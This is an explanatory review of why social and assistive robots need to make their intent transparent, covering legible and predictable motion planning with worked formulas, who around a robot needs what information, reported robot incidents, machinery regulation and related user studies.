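# Transparency of Robot Intent as a Safety Requirement for Social and Assistive Robots

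## What robot intent is and who needs to know it

Social robots work by interacting with people, whether by talking, gesturing, asking questions, leading an exercise or keeping someone company. Pepper, a humanoid robot from SoftBank Robotics, is a well-known example. Assistive robots help people with physical or cognitive tasks, as a robotic arm does when it brings a drink to someone who cannot lift a glass. Many robots are both. *This Was (Not) Intended* (Kassem and Saad, 2023) discusses "socially assistive" robots, which take on part of the role of a caregiver, coach or teacher without touching the person, such as one that supported a patient through cardiac rehabilitation. Robots can also interact socially through touch. The designs reviewed in *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues, 2023) include a "hearing dog" built on a Roomba robot vacuum, which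 gently bumps into deaf people to alert them that something needs their attention.

All these machines act close to people who did not program them and cannot see their plans. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes this as an asymmetry between what the person knows about the robot and the model and plan the robot acts on. People guess at what they don't know, and they step forward, hold out a hand or look away based on those guesses.

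### Three layers of intent

Robot intent is what a robot is set to do next and the goal that action serves. The term does not imply that the robot is conscious. A goal can be as simple as a target state in the control software, such as "cup in gripper".

Take a care robot beside a hospital bed. On a table at the far side stand a cup of water and, a few centimetres away, the patient's glasses. The arm starts across the bed, above the patient's legs. Its intent has three layers:

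- The next movement: the gripper will cross the blanket at a certain height and speed, and close above the table.
- The goal: to pick up the cup, not the glasses, and bring it to the patient.
- The reason for the goal: the patient asked for water, or perhaps a nurse set the robot to offer a drink every two hours.

The layers of intent can go wrong separately. For example, a robot may move its arm safely while bringing a drink to a patient who must fast before an operation. Someone who knows only the arm's next movement can keep clear of it but may not realize that the patient shouldn't have the drink.

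*Designing Intent* (Chiossi, Rasch and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar division for factory robots into an operational level (what the robot is doing now), a tactical level (how it will reach its next goal) and a strategic level (why). It is a position paper, so it does not test whether sorting messages this way helps anyone. The tactical level differs slightly from the goal layer above because it concerns the route to a goal, such as the order of assembly steps.

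Most research has focused on communicating the robot's next movement. Pascher and colleagues found 172 communicated intents in 77 papers, and 54% of these intents were about motion. The others called for attention, displayed the robot's state (a screen that reads "moving", or a highlight around each object the sensors have detected) or gave the person an instruction, such as a request to open a door. None of these categories covers the robot's reason for pursuing its goal. The emphasis on motion is partly due to the review's scope, since it set out to find work on motion. Still, a designer who wants to convey why a robot arm is reaching for a cup has much less research to draw on than one who wants to convey where the arm is going.

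### Legible, predictable, explainable, transparent

Legible motion lets an observer infer a robot's correct goal quickly and confidently, while predictable motion matches what an observer would expect, given the goal. These definitions, from *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), have become the usual reference. Robotics researchers long assumed that predictable motion would also be legible, but Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that the two properties are different and often contradict each other.

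Legibility and predictability involve opposite inferences. Legible motion helps an observer infer the goal from the action, as when someone sees coffee beans going into a grinder and infers that coffee is on the way. Predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects, as when someone who knows that coffee is on the way expects beans to go into the grinder. Dragan and Srinivasa score legibility with a formula based on the probability an observer would assign to the true goal partway through the movement. They also compare the two properties to handwriting, since people make some effort to write legibly when others must read the page but use their habitual scrawl in a diary.

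At the bedside, a nurse who has just sent the robot for the cup expects the arm to go straight there, so a straight reach is predictable to her. The patient, who didn't hear the instruction, can't tell for most of that reach whether the arm is going for the cup or the glasses, because they lie in nearly the same direction. If the arm swings a little wide, on the side away from the glasses, the patient can tell sooner that it is heading for the cup, but the nurse may wonder about the detour.

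In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) surveyed work on robot planning and found that these words are used with overlapping and sometimes conflicting meanings. They call behaviour "explicable" when it fits the observer's expectations, and a plan "predictable" only when the observer can tell which of several possible continuations will follow. If the arm could pass equally well over the patient's knees or feet, neither route would be surprising, but nobody could tell which it would take until it committed to one. This is a safety problem that a definition based only on matching expectations can hide. Predictability here keeps Dragan and Srinivasa's meaning: how closely behaviour matches what an observer expects when the goal is already known. However, an observer with two equally good expectations still needs help telling which one the robot will follow.

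*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft of an engineering standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, which later became IEEE 7001-2021. The standard treats explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can access. One example is a care robot that answers "why did you do that?" in simple language and, at a higher level, answers "what would you do if I fell down?" In the cup example, "You asked for water" is an explanation for the patient. A log of joint angles and planner costs might help an engineer but would not help the patient understand what the robot did.

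Of the four terms, "transparency" has the most meanings. In *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024) collect definitions that equate it with predictability, with users' understanding of a robot's abilities, intent and constraints, and with the robot's offering explanations. Chakraborti and colleagues note that some planning research uses it to mean legibility. Winfield and colleagues quote a British research council's principles of robotics, in which it means that nobody should mistake a robot for anything but a machine.

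Transparency here means honest information about a robot's actions, aims and limits, in a form its recipient can use. The IEEE draft's similar definition also requires honesty and a form meaningful to the recipient. The honesty condition matters because legibility does not require honesty. An arm could swing clearly towards the cup and then take the glasses. The definition also covers information that the designers supply, such as a manual, so the robot need not provide all of it. Winfield and colleagues warn that transparency can be very hard to build into systems based on neural networks. These include robots with a learned controller, which is a network trained on data to turn sensor input and instructions into movements. Such a controller may have no separate record of its goal that a display could show.

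People who meet a robot may not draw these distinctions, which are meant for designers. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed 322 people still pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station, and varied whether its behaviour was high or low in explainability, legibility and predictability. Changing any one of the three shifted the ratings on every part of the questionnaire. Explanations had the largest effect on the overall score (a partial eta squared, a standard measure of effect size, of 0.18), ahead of predictability (0.08) and legibility (0.03). Legibility may have had so little effect because still pictures can hardly show movement. The ratings also measure how transparent the robot seemed, not whether participants could have said where it was going.

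### How people anticipate one another

People solve the same problem among themselves with very little talk. Psychologists use the term joint action for the ability to coordinate with others on a shared task. It rests partly on following each other's gaze, predicting each other's next action, and feeling a partner's intention through the forces on an object both are carrying (Gildert, Millard and colleagues, 2018, *The Need for Combining Implicit and Explicit Communication in Cooperative Robotic Systems*).

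When one person hands an object to another, the duration, height and speed of the giver's movement contain information for the receiver, according to *A systematic review of handover actions in human dyads* (Kopnarski, Rudisch and Voelcker-Rehage, 2023). People move heavy things differently from light ones, so the receiver can prepare a suitable grip before touching the object, and can notice that a milk carton they expected to be full is empty. People also exaggerate their movements on purpose. In an example from *Communicative modulations of early action components support the prediction of distal goals*, a pianist in a duo may lift her arms unusually high just before the first note so that her partner can time the entry. According to the theory in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, people accept a less efficient movement because a partner who understands it sooner makes the joint task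 go better.

Strangers who meet in a corridor have even less time. In *Quantifying mutual hesitation and identifying kinematic predictors in near-collision avoidance in walking*, Sato, Keck and Cañal-Bruland (2026) had 45 pairs walk towards each other along a taped lane and pass in a short zone, of one of two lengths, where they could step aside. In 8 to 9% of trials, both people hesitated because each misjudged the side on which the other would pass. These trials differed from the smooth ones mainly in head direction, and only in the last 0.3 to 0.4 seconds before someone stepped aside. Hesitation was less likely when the two heads had turned apart. Shoulder and hip direction differed even later, and only in the longer zone.

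This correlation does not prove that the walkers used each other's heads as a cue, and their average age was 22, so they were not typical of people in a care home. Researchers also disagree about whether walkers rely on gaze. Sato and colleagues cite an experiment in which wearing sunglasses did not disturb coordination but using a phone did, while *Waist rotation angle as indicator of probable human collision-avoidance direction* cites evidence that walkers do infer an oncoming person's direction from gaze. Either way, a person's body provides some indication of where they are about to go.

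A robot does not signal its next movement as a person does unless someone designs it to. A wheeled base can turn on the spot with no head or shoulders to turn first. The camera that guides an arm may sit on its wrist or on the ceiling, so there is no visible equivalent of a person glancing at a cup before reaching for it. A strong motor can lift a full cup and an empty one at the same speed, so the speed gives no hint of the weight. If a robot has a human-like head, people are likely to read its direction as a cue whether or not it has anything to do with the next movement.

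Designers can supply two kinds of cue. An implicit signal is carried by the robot's ordinary behaviour, such as its path, speed or posture. An explicit signal is one the robot produces only to inform, such as a light, a sound, a projected arrow or a sentence. Gildert and colleagues distinguish the two by purpose, defining explicit communication as deliberate and implicit communication as what others infer. An arm path that a designer bent on purpose falls between these definitions. It counts as implicit here because the same movement also fetches a cup. People combine both kinds of cue and check one against the other. Gildert and colleagues note that when two people carry a box and one shouts "Stop!" but keeps walking, the other is likely to interpret the shout differently than if the person had stopped.

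### Who needs to know what, and how soon

Pascher and colleagues classify the people around a robot by their involvement in its task: collaborators share it, observers supervise it, coworkers do something else in the same workspace, and bystanders merely happen to be there. Homes and hospitals call for a slightly different list: the collaborator, the bystander, the carer and the remote supervisor. (The IEEE standard has five groups, among them certifiers and accident investigators, who need their information before or after the event.)

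A collaborator, such as the patient waiting for the cup, shares a task with the robot. The patient mostly needs details of the next movement, including where the cup will arrive and when the gripper will let go. During the handover, this information is useful only if it arrives within fractions of a second. But a patient lying in bed cannot step back as a factory worker can, so they also need to know the plan before the arm starts moving, while there is still time to refuse. Under shared control, the user's commands and the robot's assistance jointly determine the motion, so the user also needs to know which part of the motion comes from the robot.

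The visitor in the chair by the bed is a bystander, someone near the robot who has no task with it and no training in its signals. The visitor needs to know where the robot is going and whether its path will cross theirs, early enough to move a foot or a handbag, and through a signal they can understand at first sight. The reason for the trip matters less to them. Pascher and colleagues point out that bystanders are usually busy with something else, so the robot often has to get their attention before it can communicate its movement.

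For the carer, a nurse or a relative responsible for the patient, the reason for the robot's action may matter most. Pascher and colleagues do not include this role, perhaps because a carer keeps changing roles. She helps the robot with the tray, leaves the room, and comes back to find the cup empty. She needs to know what the robot was trying to do, on whose instruction, whether it finished, and what it cannot do. Much of that can wait until she next checks on the patient, but the fasting order has to come up before the cup reaches the patient. If she wrongly assumes that the robot checks such orders, she is overtrusting it, which means relying on it more than its reliability warrants. More information may not prevent this, since Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that transparency can itself lead to overtrust and that long explanations can overload people. A signal that suits the carer may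 also not suit the patient. Kassem and Saad note, for example, that beeps could disturb people in a hospital.

A remote supervisor watches through the robot's cameras and may have other robots to attend to. The job is oversight, which is people's ability to monitor, question, stop or correct a robot and to investigate it afterwards. The supervisor needs to see the planned path, the objects the robot has detected and any sign of a fault. Chiossi and colleagues suggest that supervisors benefit from strategic information while operators need operational cues. This seems right for routine monitoring, but when the arm is about to hit a drip stand, the supervisor needs to know the next movement as urgently as anyone at the bedside. The supervisor also needs to know it earlier, because it takes time to understand what is happening in a distant room and the connection adds a delay.

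Research covers these groups very unevenly. Of the 172 intents in the review by Pascher and colleagues, 94 were communicated to observers, 37 to collaborators and 23 to bystanders. Forty-two papers were set in workplaces and only five in homes. Advice on what a patient or a visiting relative can understand is therefore based mostly on studies of people at work.

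## How a misread robot causes harm, and what signalling can prevent

A wrong guess about a robot does no harm by itself. The harm comes from what the person then does, or leaves undone.

### From a wrong guess to an injury

A misread robot can cause harm even when it works as its designers intended. The robot sets off, turns, or stops for no obvious reason, and someone nearby forms a wrong expectation about what it will do next. Acting on that expectation, the person may step into the robot's path, freeze, pull away, push back, or decide that nothing needs doing. This can lead to a collision, a fall, or an unfinished task, such as a dose of medicine left in its box.

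In an invented case, a delivery robot in a hospital corridor slows down to let a man with a walking frame go by. He thinks it is about to turn into a side room, so he moves to the side where it plans to pass him. It corrects its path, and so does he. Sato and colleagues saw the same mutual hesitation in their corridor experiment, but a man who needs a frame to stay upright could fall while changing direction, even if the robot never touches him.

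Handing over an object can go wrong in a less obvious way. The arm at the bedside holds out the cup and opens its gripper only when it detects a pull. The patient thinks the gripper has already let go, so she lifts gently. When the cup doesn't move, she tugs, and the gripper opens while she is pulling hard. The drink can spill, which is a nuisance if it is cold water but could scald her if it is hot tea.

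When a robot lifts a person, the person's reactions affect the load. Suppose a woman expects the robot to pause once its arms are under hers, but it starts lifting immediately. She stiffens and grabs the armrest, holding herself down while the robot pulls her up. If she suddenly lets go, her weight shifts in a way that the robot's planned motion does not account for.

The sooner a person understands a robot's signal, the more time they have to act. In another invented example, a person and a robot are 6 m apart and approach each other at a combined 2 m/s, so they will meet in 3 seconds. If the person understands the signal after 0.5 seconds, they have 2.5 seconds left to act. If they need 2 seconds to understand it, they have only 1 second left. Someone who takes 1.5 seconds to steer a walking frame aside has a second to spare in the first case and is half a second too late in the second.

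The robot's speed matters at least as much. Suppose a person moves toward the robot at 1.2 m/s, and the robot stops when they are 6 m apart. If the person takes the full 2 seconds to work out what the robot is doing, they still have 3 seconds before they reach it, slightly more than the quick signal gave them with the robot still moving.

### What the incident records show

The incident closest to this sequence happened in Macau in March 2026. A woman looking at her phone on an evening walk noticed a humanoid robot behind her and shouted at it, "You're making my heart race!" CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot* cites police as saying that the robot had not touched or injured her, but she felt unwell and needed hospital treatment. The robot belonged to an education centre that used it for promotion. The head of the centre said in The Indian Express' *‘Tech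 needs manners’* that the woman had stopped on a narrow pavement, the robot was simply waiting behind her, and its lights may have startled her when she turned round.

If the operator's account is right, the robot's intent was harmless and she had no way of knowing it. But her first problem was that she did not know the robot was there. An arrow on its chest or a carefully shaped path would have been useless while she was facing the other way. A sound might have helped, or it might have frightened her sooner.

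A much worse injury, at a science museum in Xiangyang, China, on 12 November 2025, does not fit the sequence. City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* reports that a robot that a staff member was controlling remotely moved forward during a performance and kicked a girl in the face. She needed three stitches. A museum official said the operator "did not properly judge the safe distance". The girl's mother, who studied the surveillance video, told the Chinese outlet 紫牛新闻 (*5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落*, 2026) that the robot took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun round while her daughter stood still.

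The girl surely did not expect a kick, but a wrong guess about the robot did not lead her into it. A warning might have given a teacher time to pull her back. A barrier would have been better, but her mother says there was neither a barrier nor a cordon. The museum says the robot was rehearsing, not performing in a scheduled public show. World Journal's *女童看表演遭宇樹機器人踢斷牙、臉留疤 談了9個月終和解* reported that the parties settled on 28 August 2026 without disclosing the amount.

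Appearance alone can also frighten people. In November 2026 a hospital in Nanjing removed a humanoid robot installed to guide patients after its long black hair, drooping head and excessive likeness to a person alarmed visitors, according to 서 (2026), in *귀신인 줄 알고 기절할 뻔”…中 병원 고객 푹 숙인 '긴 생머리 여성'*. That account does not suggest that anyone misjudged where the robot was going. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) mentions a delivery robot that caught fire and another that crashed into a car, but neither accident, as described there, depended on what a bystander expected.

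None of these records shows that misread intent caused a physical injury. They are mostly press reports that rely on police, operators and relatives, and nobody established what the people involved had expected the robot to do. In Xiangyang, the mother says the family repeatedly asked for the robot's run logs, the operator's training records and the investigation report, and received none. The robots in Macau and Xiangyang were used for promotion or performance, so these cases are also weak evidence about machines that feed or lift people.

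Accidents caused by misread robot intent may be more common than the lack of proven cases suggests. If a care-home resident trips while backing away from a robot, staff will probably record a fall and may not mention the robot. For now, the case for treating misread intent as a hazard rests on laboratory evidence and an understanding of how misreading could lead to injury, not on accident statistics.

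### Why informing people comes last

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery requires manufacturers to address safety in a fixed order. They must first eliminate hazards or, where they cannot, minimise risks through the design itself. Then they must add protective measures against the risks that remain. Finally, they must inform users of any remaining risk and say whether anyone needs training or protective equipment.

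In the cup example, the first step could be to move the table to the near side of the bed, so that the arm never crosses the patient's legs, or to choose a lighter and slower arm. The second step, protection, could be a sensor that stops the arm on contact. A light or a spoken announcement would come third. This order makes sense because each step relies more on people than the one before. Moving the table protects even a sleeping patient, while an announcement protects only someone who hears it, understands it and can act on it.

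The regulation has a similar fallback for starting a machine. If the operator cannot check that the danger zone is empty, and the control system cannot block a start while someone is inside, the machine must give a warning signal early enough for people to leave or prevent the start. A patient in bed cannot leave, so a warning helps her little unless she can also stop the arm by pressing a button or saying no.

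All this supports a serious objection to signalling intent as a safety measure. If informing people is the weakest step, designers should focus on limiting the robot's force and making it avoid people, because expectations hardly matter once the robot cannot hit anyone hard. Much of this objection is correct. Force limits protect a toddler, a blind person and a visitor absorbed in a phone, any of whom might miss a projected arrow. In Xiangyang, distance and a barrier would have done more than any signal.

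Keeping a distance and limiting force work less well as protections in assistive tasks. A robot cannot wash, feed or lift someone without touching them. Force limits still apply, but they must allow a lifting robot to carry a person's weight. They also don't limit the person's own movements, and someone can be hurt by jerking their head towards a spoon or recoiling over the edge of a bed.

*Expectable Motion Unit* (Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues, 2021) tested how often a robot arm provokes such reactions. Twenty-nine adults sat one at a time at a table and answered quiz questions on a tablet while the arm traced squares at a distance. At some point the arm moved straight towards them and stopped between 0 and 25 cm from the tablet. It moved at 0.25 m/s in one set of trials, a speed the researchers treated as safe, and at 0.55 to 1 m/s in the other. Two coders searched the videos for signs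 of startle or surprise, from blinks and raised eyebrows to jerking shoulders, ducking and freezing.

The first approach, which the participants did not expect, produced significantly more of these signs than the later ones. This is the experiment's strongest evidence that knowing what a robot will do prevents startle, but people also get used to a movement by seeing it again, which could also explain the difference.

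From the later approaches, Kirschner and colleagues derived a speed limit that tightens as the arm gets closer to the person. Within 30 cm the arm moves at the lowest of three speeds:

v = min(v_task, v_injury, v_startle)

Here v_task is the speed the job calls for, v_injury is the highest speed that is safe for the body according to collision data, and v_startle is the speed at which no more than 15% of approaches are expected to startle the person. In a check with 11 participants, the limit kept reactions to 5% or less when the arm stopped at least 15 cm away, and to 13% at 10 cm. The two coders put the rate at 14% and 19% at 5 cm, and at 25% and 50% at the closest point, about 4 cm from the fingertips, although the arm was moving at only 3 cm per second.

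A feeding or washing robot works at exactly those distances, so slowing down may not be enough there. But the percentages probably overstate the danger, because a widened eye counts as much as a flinch. The participants were seated adults with average ages of 34 and 28 in the two experiments, facing one type of arm, and Kirschner and colleagues say that the results do not generalise. They also left the first approach out of the calculation, although it may be the only one a visitor ever sees.

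People who work in elder care have the same concern. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), stakeholders said that residents are so vulnerable that any unexpected fright could endanger them. They said a robot that walks residents to therapy should give clear directions and match their pace. The study recorded opinions about a likely risk and did not count falls, but the opinions come from people who know how easily residents fall.

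The objection therefore rules out signalling as a substitute for safe design, but not as an addition to it. Kirschner and colleagues' own remedy was a speed limit, which belongs to the earlier steps. Some signalling arguably belongs there too. If an arm starts gently and takes a route that lets the patient see where it is going, the designer has changed the movement itself, not just added a warning. The regulation does not classify robot movement in this way, although it separately requires some machines to communicate their planned actions to operators.

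### Alerts that people stop acting on

Harm can also follow when a person does nothing. Many assistive robots tell someone about a hazard, such as an oven left on or tablets still in the box, rather than removing it themselves. Menon explains in *Considering human/machine interactions* that this is deliberate, because designers want users to keep doing things for themselves, an aim known as reablement. The robot gives the reminder and the user completes the safety measure, so the measure fails if the user has stopped listening.

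In *Does A Loss Of Social Credibility Impact Robot Safety?* (2019), Menon and Holthaus named the quality that keeps users listening to a robot "social credibility". It is roughly how well the robot follows the social norms of its setting, such as norms about how often to interrupt and how close to come. A robot can lose credibility through a clumsy action and regain it later.

Their group at the University of Hertfordshire then tried to measure the effect. For *How a Robot’s Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance?*, Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian (2019) invited 30 people, one at a time, to solve Sudoku puzzles in a house fitted out for robot research. A mobile robot interrupted each participant with four warnings: one that the oven was on, two about power plugs left on in the kitchen, and a last one that a Pepper robot in the bedroom was overheating. Participants could act on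 a warning or ignore it.

The robot behaved politely towards half the participants. It greeted them from a suitable distance, approached from the front with its head up and said "Excuse me?" With the other 15, it stayed too far away during the greeting, passed too close, interrupted from behind with its head down and said "Hey!" The warnings had the same wording for both groups.

People with the polite robot tended to respond more, especially to the second warning about the plugs, when responses had dropped overall. If they got up, they almost always switched the device off. With the rude robot, some got up, looked and left it on, and those who switched the plugs off took longer on average. There was no such delay in switching off Pepper.

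Holthaus and colleagues report that none of these differences was statistically significant, and they had not expected significance with 15 people per group. Participants may not have seen the two robots as very different. On a five-point scale, they rated the polite one 3.96 for likeability and the rude one 3.58, and they rated the rude one slightly higher for warmth (2.79 against 2.70). The researchers also could not tell whether people obeyed the polite robot because they liked it or because they trusted its judgement over their own. Menon's guidance nevertheless says that an experiment from this research programme has "demonstrated" the link between credibility and safety. If that refers to this experiment, the word is too strong, because the experiment found only a trend that a larger study could test.

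It is reasonable to worry that users will stop acting on a robot's warnings, and evidence from other machines supports this concern. Holthaus and colleagues cite drivers who switched off an irritating speed warning even though they agreed that it made driving safer, and pilots who responded to a cockpit alert by trying to debug the automation. Menon proposes that when a robot's credibility falls below a set threshold, it should drop or delay unimportant interruptions, approach more slowly and lower its volume, so that the user still reacts when it warns that the oven is on.

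The experiment varied the robot's manners, not how clearly it showed its intent, so its results are only indirect evidence about signalling. But a robot that announces every arm movement also interrupts people. If the patient learns to ignore these announcements, she may also miss a warning that her tea is very hot.

### When a robot looks like a threat

A person who misreads a robot as dangerous may fight it, and Zhu and colleagues argue that United States law could often justify this. Self-defence there generally requires a reasonable belief that physical harm is imminent, and a response in proportion to the threat. A mistaken belief qualifies if it is reasonable given what the person knew, and most people know little about robots. Destroying a robot could be proportionate even to a modest threat, because a robot is property with no right to protect itself.

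They illustrate this with hypothetical encounters in which the robot behaves sensibly by current standards. In one, a robot follows a tired person home at night, quietly and at a constant distance, until there is room to overtake. The distance is meant to be polite, but to the person it looks like stalking. In another, a legged robot bumps into someone at a blind corner and sits down, which its designers meant as a harmless default. The person has a split second to interpret the movement and finds it alarming.

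The argument is about what courts could accept, and the scenarios do not show how often people would attack a robot. Some experimental evidence suggests that robots provoke stronger reactions than people do. In a study that Zhu and colleagues cite, participants stepped back or adjusted their eye contact more often when a robot entered their personal space than when a human did. Stepping back is a much milder reaction than hitting, but it may be more dangerous for a frail person.

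Zhu and colleagues confine their analysis to robots in public places because they expect people close to a care robot to have had training or to know it well. That seems optimistic, since a visitor has had no training and a patient with dementia may not remember the robot from yesterday. If such a patient pushes the robot's arm away while it is holding a cup of hot tea, preventing a scald will be more urgent than deciding who was legally in the right. A care robot therefore has to treat resistance as a possible refusal and not push through it.

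They recommend that companies tell the public that a person's safety always matters more than the robot, even if the robot ends up damaged. They ask researchers to look for robot behaviours that people interpret consistently, and to study how attitudes differ between groups, especially marginalised ones. They also say standards bodies should specify how robots ought to behave around people who neither use them nor understand them.

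They doubt that explanations will help these bystanders much. A passer-by may be wearing headphones or not speak the robot's language, and will rarely be able to ask the robot afterwards what it was doing. They think legible behaviour is more promising, but it can also go wrong. In their remaining scenario, a robot tries to be as legible as possible to someone waiting for a bus by staying in the middle of their field of view. It blocks their view of the bus numbers, comes closer, and frightens them.

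## Movement that reveals where the robot is going

The robot at the bus stop was easy to see, but its position did not show where it was going. A robot's path can show its goal if the path suits that goal and would be a poor way to reach any other. If a robot in a corridor moves towards one wall while an approaching person is still several metres away, the person can work out which side will be free. This is an implicit signal, so it needs no lamp or speaker.

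### The observer's guess as a formula

People tend to assume that others move efficiently towards whatever they want to reach. Psychologists call this the principle of rational action, and Dragan and Srinivasa cite evidence that people apply it to robots too. An observer can therefore compare the possible goals and favour the one that makes the movement look least wasteful. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, write the resulting belief as a probability:

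P(g | path) = exp(−C(path, g)/λ) / Σ exp(−C(path, g′)/λ)

The left side is the observer's belief, after seeing the path so far, that the robot's goal is g. A goal can be an object, a place or a side on which to pass. C(path, g) is the cost of the path if the goal is g. It is low when the path leads efficiently to g and high when the path would be a detour. The sum runs over all candidate goals g′, so the beliefs add up to 1. λ represents the observer's inattention.

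Suppose a robot approaches a walker in a corridor and plans to pass on the walker's left. Its path so far has a cost of 1.0 if left is the goal and 2.0 if right is the goal. For an attentive walker with λ = 0.5, the terms for left and right are exp(−2) = 0.135 and exp(−4) = 0.018. The walker's belief that the robot will pass on the left is therefore 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.018), or 0.88. For a distracted walker with λ = 2, the same path gives a belief of only 0.62, not much better than chance.

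If the robot swings out further to the left, its path becomes slightly less efficient for passing on the left and much less efficient for passing on the right.

| Path | Cost if left (true) | Cost if right | Belief in left, λ = 0.5 | Belief in left, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Exaggerated | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

With two candidates, the belief depends only on the difference between the costs, divided by λ. The distracted walker is still less sure after seeing the exaggerated path than the attentive walker is after seeing the plain one. The costs would have to differ by 4 for the distracted walker's belief to reach 0.88, and the corridor may not be wide enough for that.

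As λ approaches zero, the observer becomes certain of the goal with the lowest cost, and as λ grows without limit, the observer considers every goal equally likely. Raising λ is a crude way to model distraction because it makes the observer slightly less sure at every moment, whereas someone reading a phone may miss the robot completely, then look up and understand it at once.

Dragan and Srinivasa's original formula has no λ, but it describes how an observer judges an unfinished movement. For each goal, it adds the cost of the movement so far to the lowest possible cost of finishing, and compares the total with the lowest possible cost from the start. The cost so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out, and the comparison between goals depends only on how much the movement has reduced the lowest cost of reaching each object. This is why the patient learns so little from a straight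 reach at the bedside.

The original formula also multiplies each term by P(G), the probability the observer assigns to that goal before the robot moves. A patient who has just asked for water already expects the arm to reach for the cup, so the arm hardly needs to exaggerate its motion. The hallway version gives all goals equal probability at the start, even though walkers often expect others to keep to one side.

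### Legible and predictable paths

Bayes' rule connects the two properties:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

The most legible path maximises P(goal | path), while the most predictable path maximises P(path | goal). Dragan and Srinivasa score predictability as exp(−C), where C is the path's cost. In the corridor, the plain path is more predictable, scoring 0.37 with a cost of 1.0, while the exaggerated path scores 0.30 with a cost of 1.2.

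The most predictable path is also the most legible when it would make no sense for any other goal. If the candidate goals are the two ends of a corridor, driving straight towards one end rules out the other, so the robot doesn't need to exaggerate its movement. But a person walking towards it still doesn't know on which side it will pass.

Timing matters too, because almost any path reveals its goal by the end. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore average the belief in the true goal G* over the whole movement and give more weight to the early part:

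legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be the time remaining, T − t. Suppose an observer assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 to the cup being the robot's target at three moments during a straight reach, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. The score is (1.5 + 1.2 + 0.9) / 6 = 0.60. A curved reach with probabilities of 0.7, 0.85 and 0.95 scores 0.79, and just over half of the increase comes from the first moment.

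### What exaggeration costs

A robot that only tried to be legible would make a poor assistant. The planner in the hallway studies minimises a combined cost:

J = a_F J_F + a_L J_L

J_F is the functional cost, a weighted sum of terms for efficiency, obstacle avoidance and people's safety. J_L is the legibility cost, the negative of the belief in the true intent, multiplied by a weight that shrinks over time. The constants a_F and a_L weight the two costs. Twenty times a second, the planner simulates 250 possible paths over the next three seconds and computes a command from the results.

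In the corridor example, suppose the plain path has a functional cost of 1.0 and the exaggerated path has one of 1.2, with the time weight ignored. The exaggerated path raises the attentive walker's belief by 0.09 but adds 0.2 to the functional cost, so the planner chooses it only if a_L is more than about 2.2 times a_F. A drip stand near the wall would raise the functional cost of the wide swing, and the planner could then choose the plain path again.

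Because J is a sum, a large enough a_L could also make the planner choose a riskier path because it is clearer. Dragan and Srinivasa saw a similar effect when they gave their planner an obstacle to avoid. The predictable path stayed well clear of the obstacle, but the legible path passed much closer to it to make the robot's goal clearer. A care robot should therefore keep a fixed minimum distance from people, even when a closer path would be more legible.

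Some scenes leave little room for exaggeration. The closer together two objects are, the wider the arm has to swing to show which one it is reaching for, and a short reach needs a proportionally stronger curve than a long one. If the cup stands between the glasses and a box of tissues, swinging away from one brings the arm nearer to the other. Dragan and Srinivasa found that the most legible path to a middle goal like this was the predictable one.

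Exaggeration can also go too far. Since only the difference between the costs matters, a very roundabout path with costs of 10 and 12 would give the attentive walker a belief of 0.98, higher than either sensible path would. A real walker would probably think the robot was broken. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that, with two goals, their planner could bend the path further and further and its score would keep rising. They fixed this by limiting the cost of the path to β (C ≤ β), which they call a "trust region". They argue that people still reason roughly as the formula assumes within that limit.

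How much a curve in the robot's path reveals depends on where the observer is. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa pointed out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that planners before 2016 assumed an observer who could see the robot's whole configuration at all times. A real person sees the robot from one place. A patient lying almost in line with the approaching arm may barely notice a curve towards or away from her face, although it is obvious to a nurse at the foot of the bed.

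### Dragan's experiments, 2013 to 2015

Before 2013, robotics researchers mostly pursued legibility indirectly, by having robots copy movements that people expect, keeping the arm in view, or borrowing animators' techniques such as a small preparatory movement. In their 2013 paper, Dragan and colleagues treated legibility as an observer's inference about the robot's goal. Later that year, Dragan and Srinivasa's *Generating Legible Motion* described a planner that could produce legible movement. The planner starts with the predictable path and bends it in small steps that raise the legibility score. This process produces exaggeration, a standard principle of animation, without anyone programming it in.

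An experiment tested the legibility and predictability of motion on 432 people recruited online. They watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human with the head cropped out reaching towards one of two objects that stood close together. In the legibility test, people stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A score that rewarded early correct answers averaged 6.75 for the legible reach and 5.73 for the predictable one, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. The difference was statistically significant but small, with the type of motion explaining about 2% of the variation in scores.

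In the predictability test, people imagined the reach they expected, drew it, and then rated how well the video matched it. The predictable path matched better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. The researchers then asked five more people what they expected HERB to do and got five different answers. One thought its large hand would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. Such disagreement makes predictable motion hard to plan, because the planner needs a cost function that reflects what the observer expects.

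Another online experiment, with 297 usable responses, varied the trust region for the moving dot from no allowance to β = 320. Legibility rose until β reached 40 and then stopped improving. It did not fall significantly even at 320, although Dragan and Srinivasa had expected it to fall once β became large enough. Most people watching the widest path had answered almost immediately, though, so the score barely reflected the middle of the movement. The researchers therefore showed 90 people the first half of a path and asked about the goal. Confidence was higher at 40 than at 320, and people who saw the widest path were more likely to think the dot was going for neither object.

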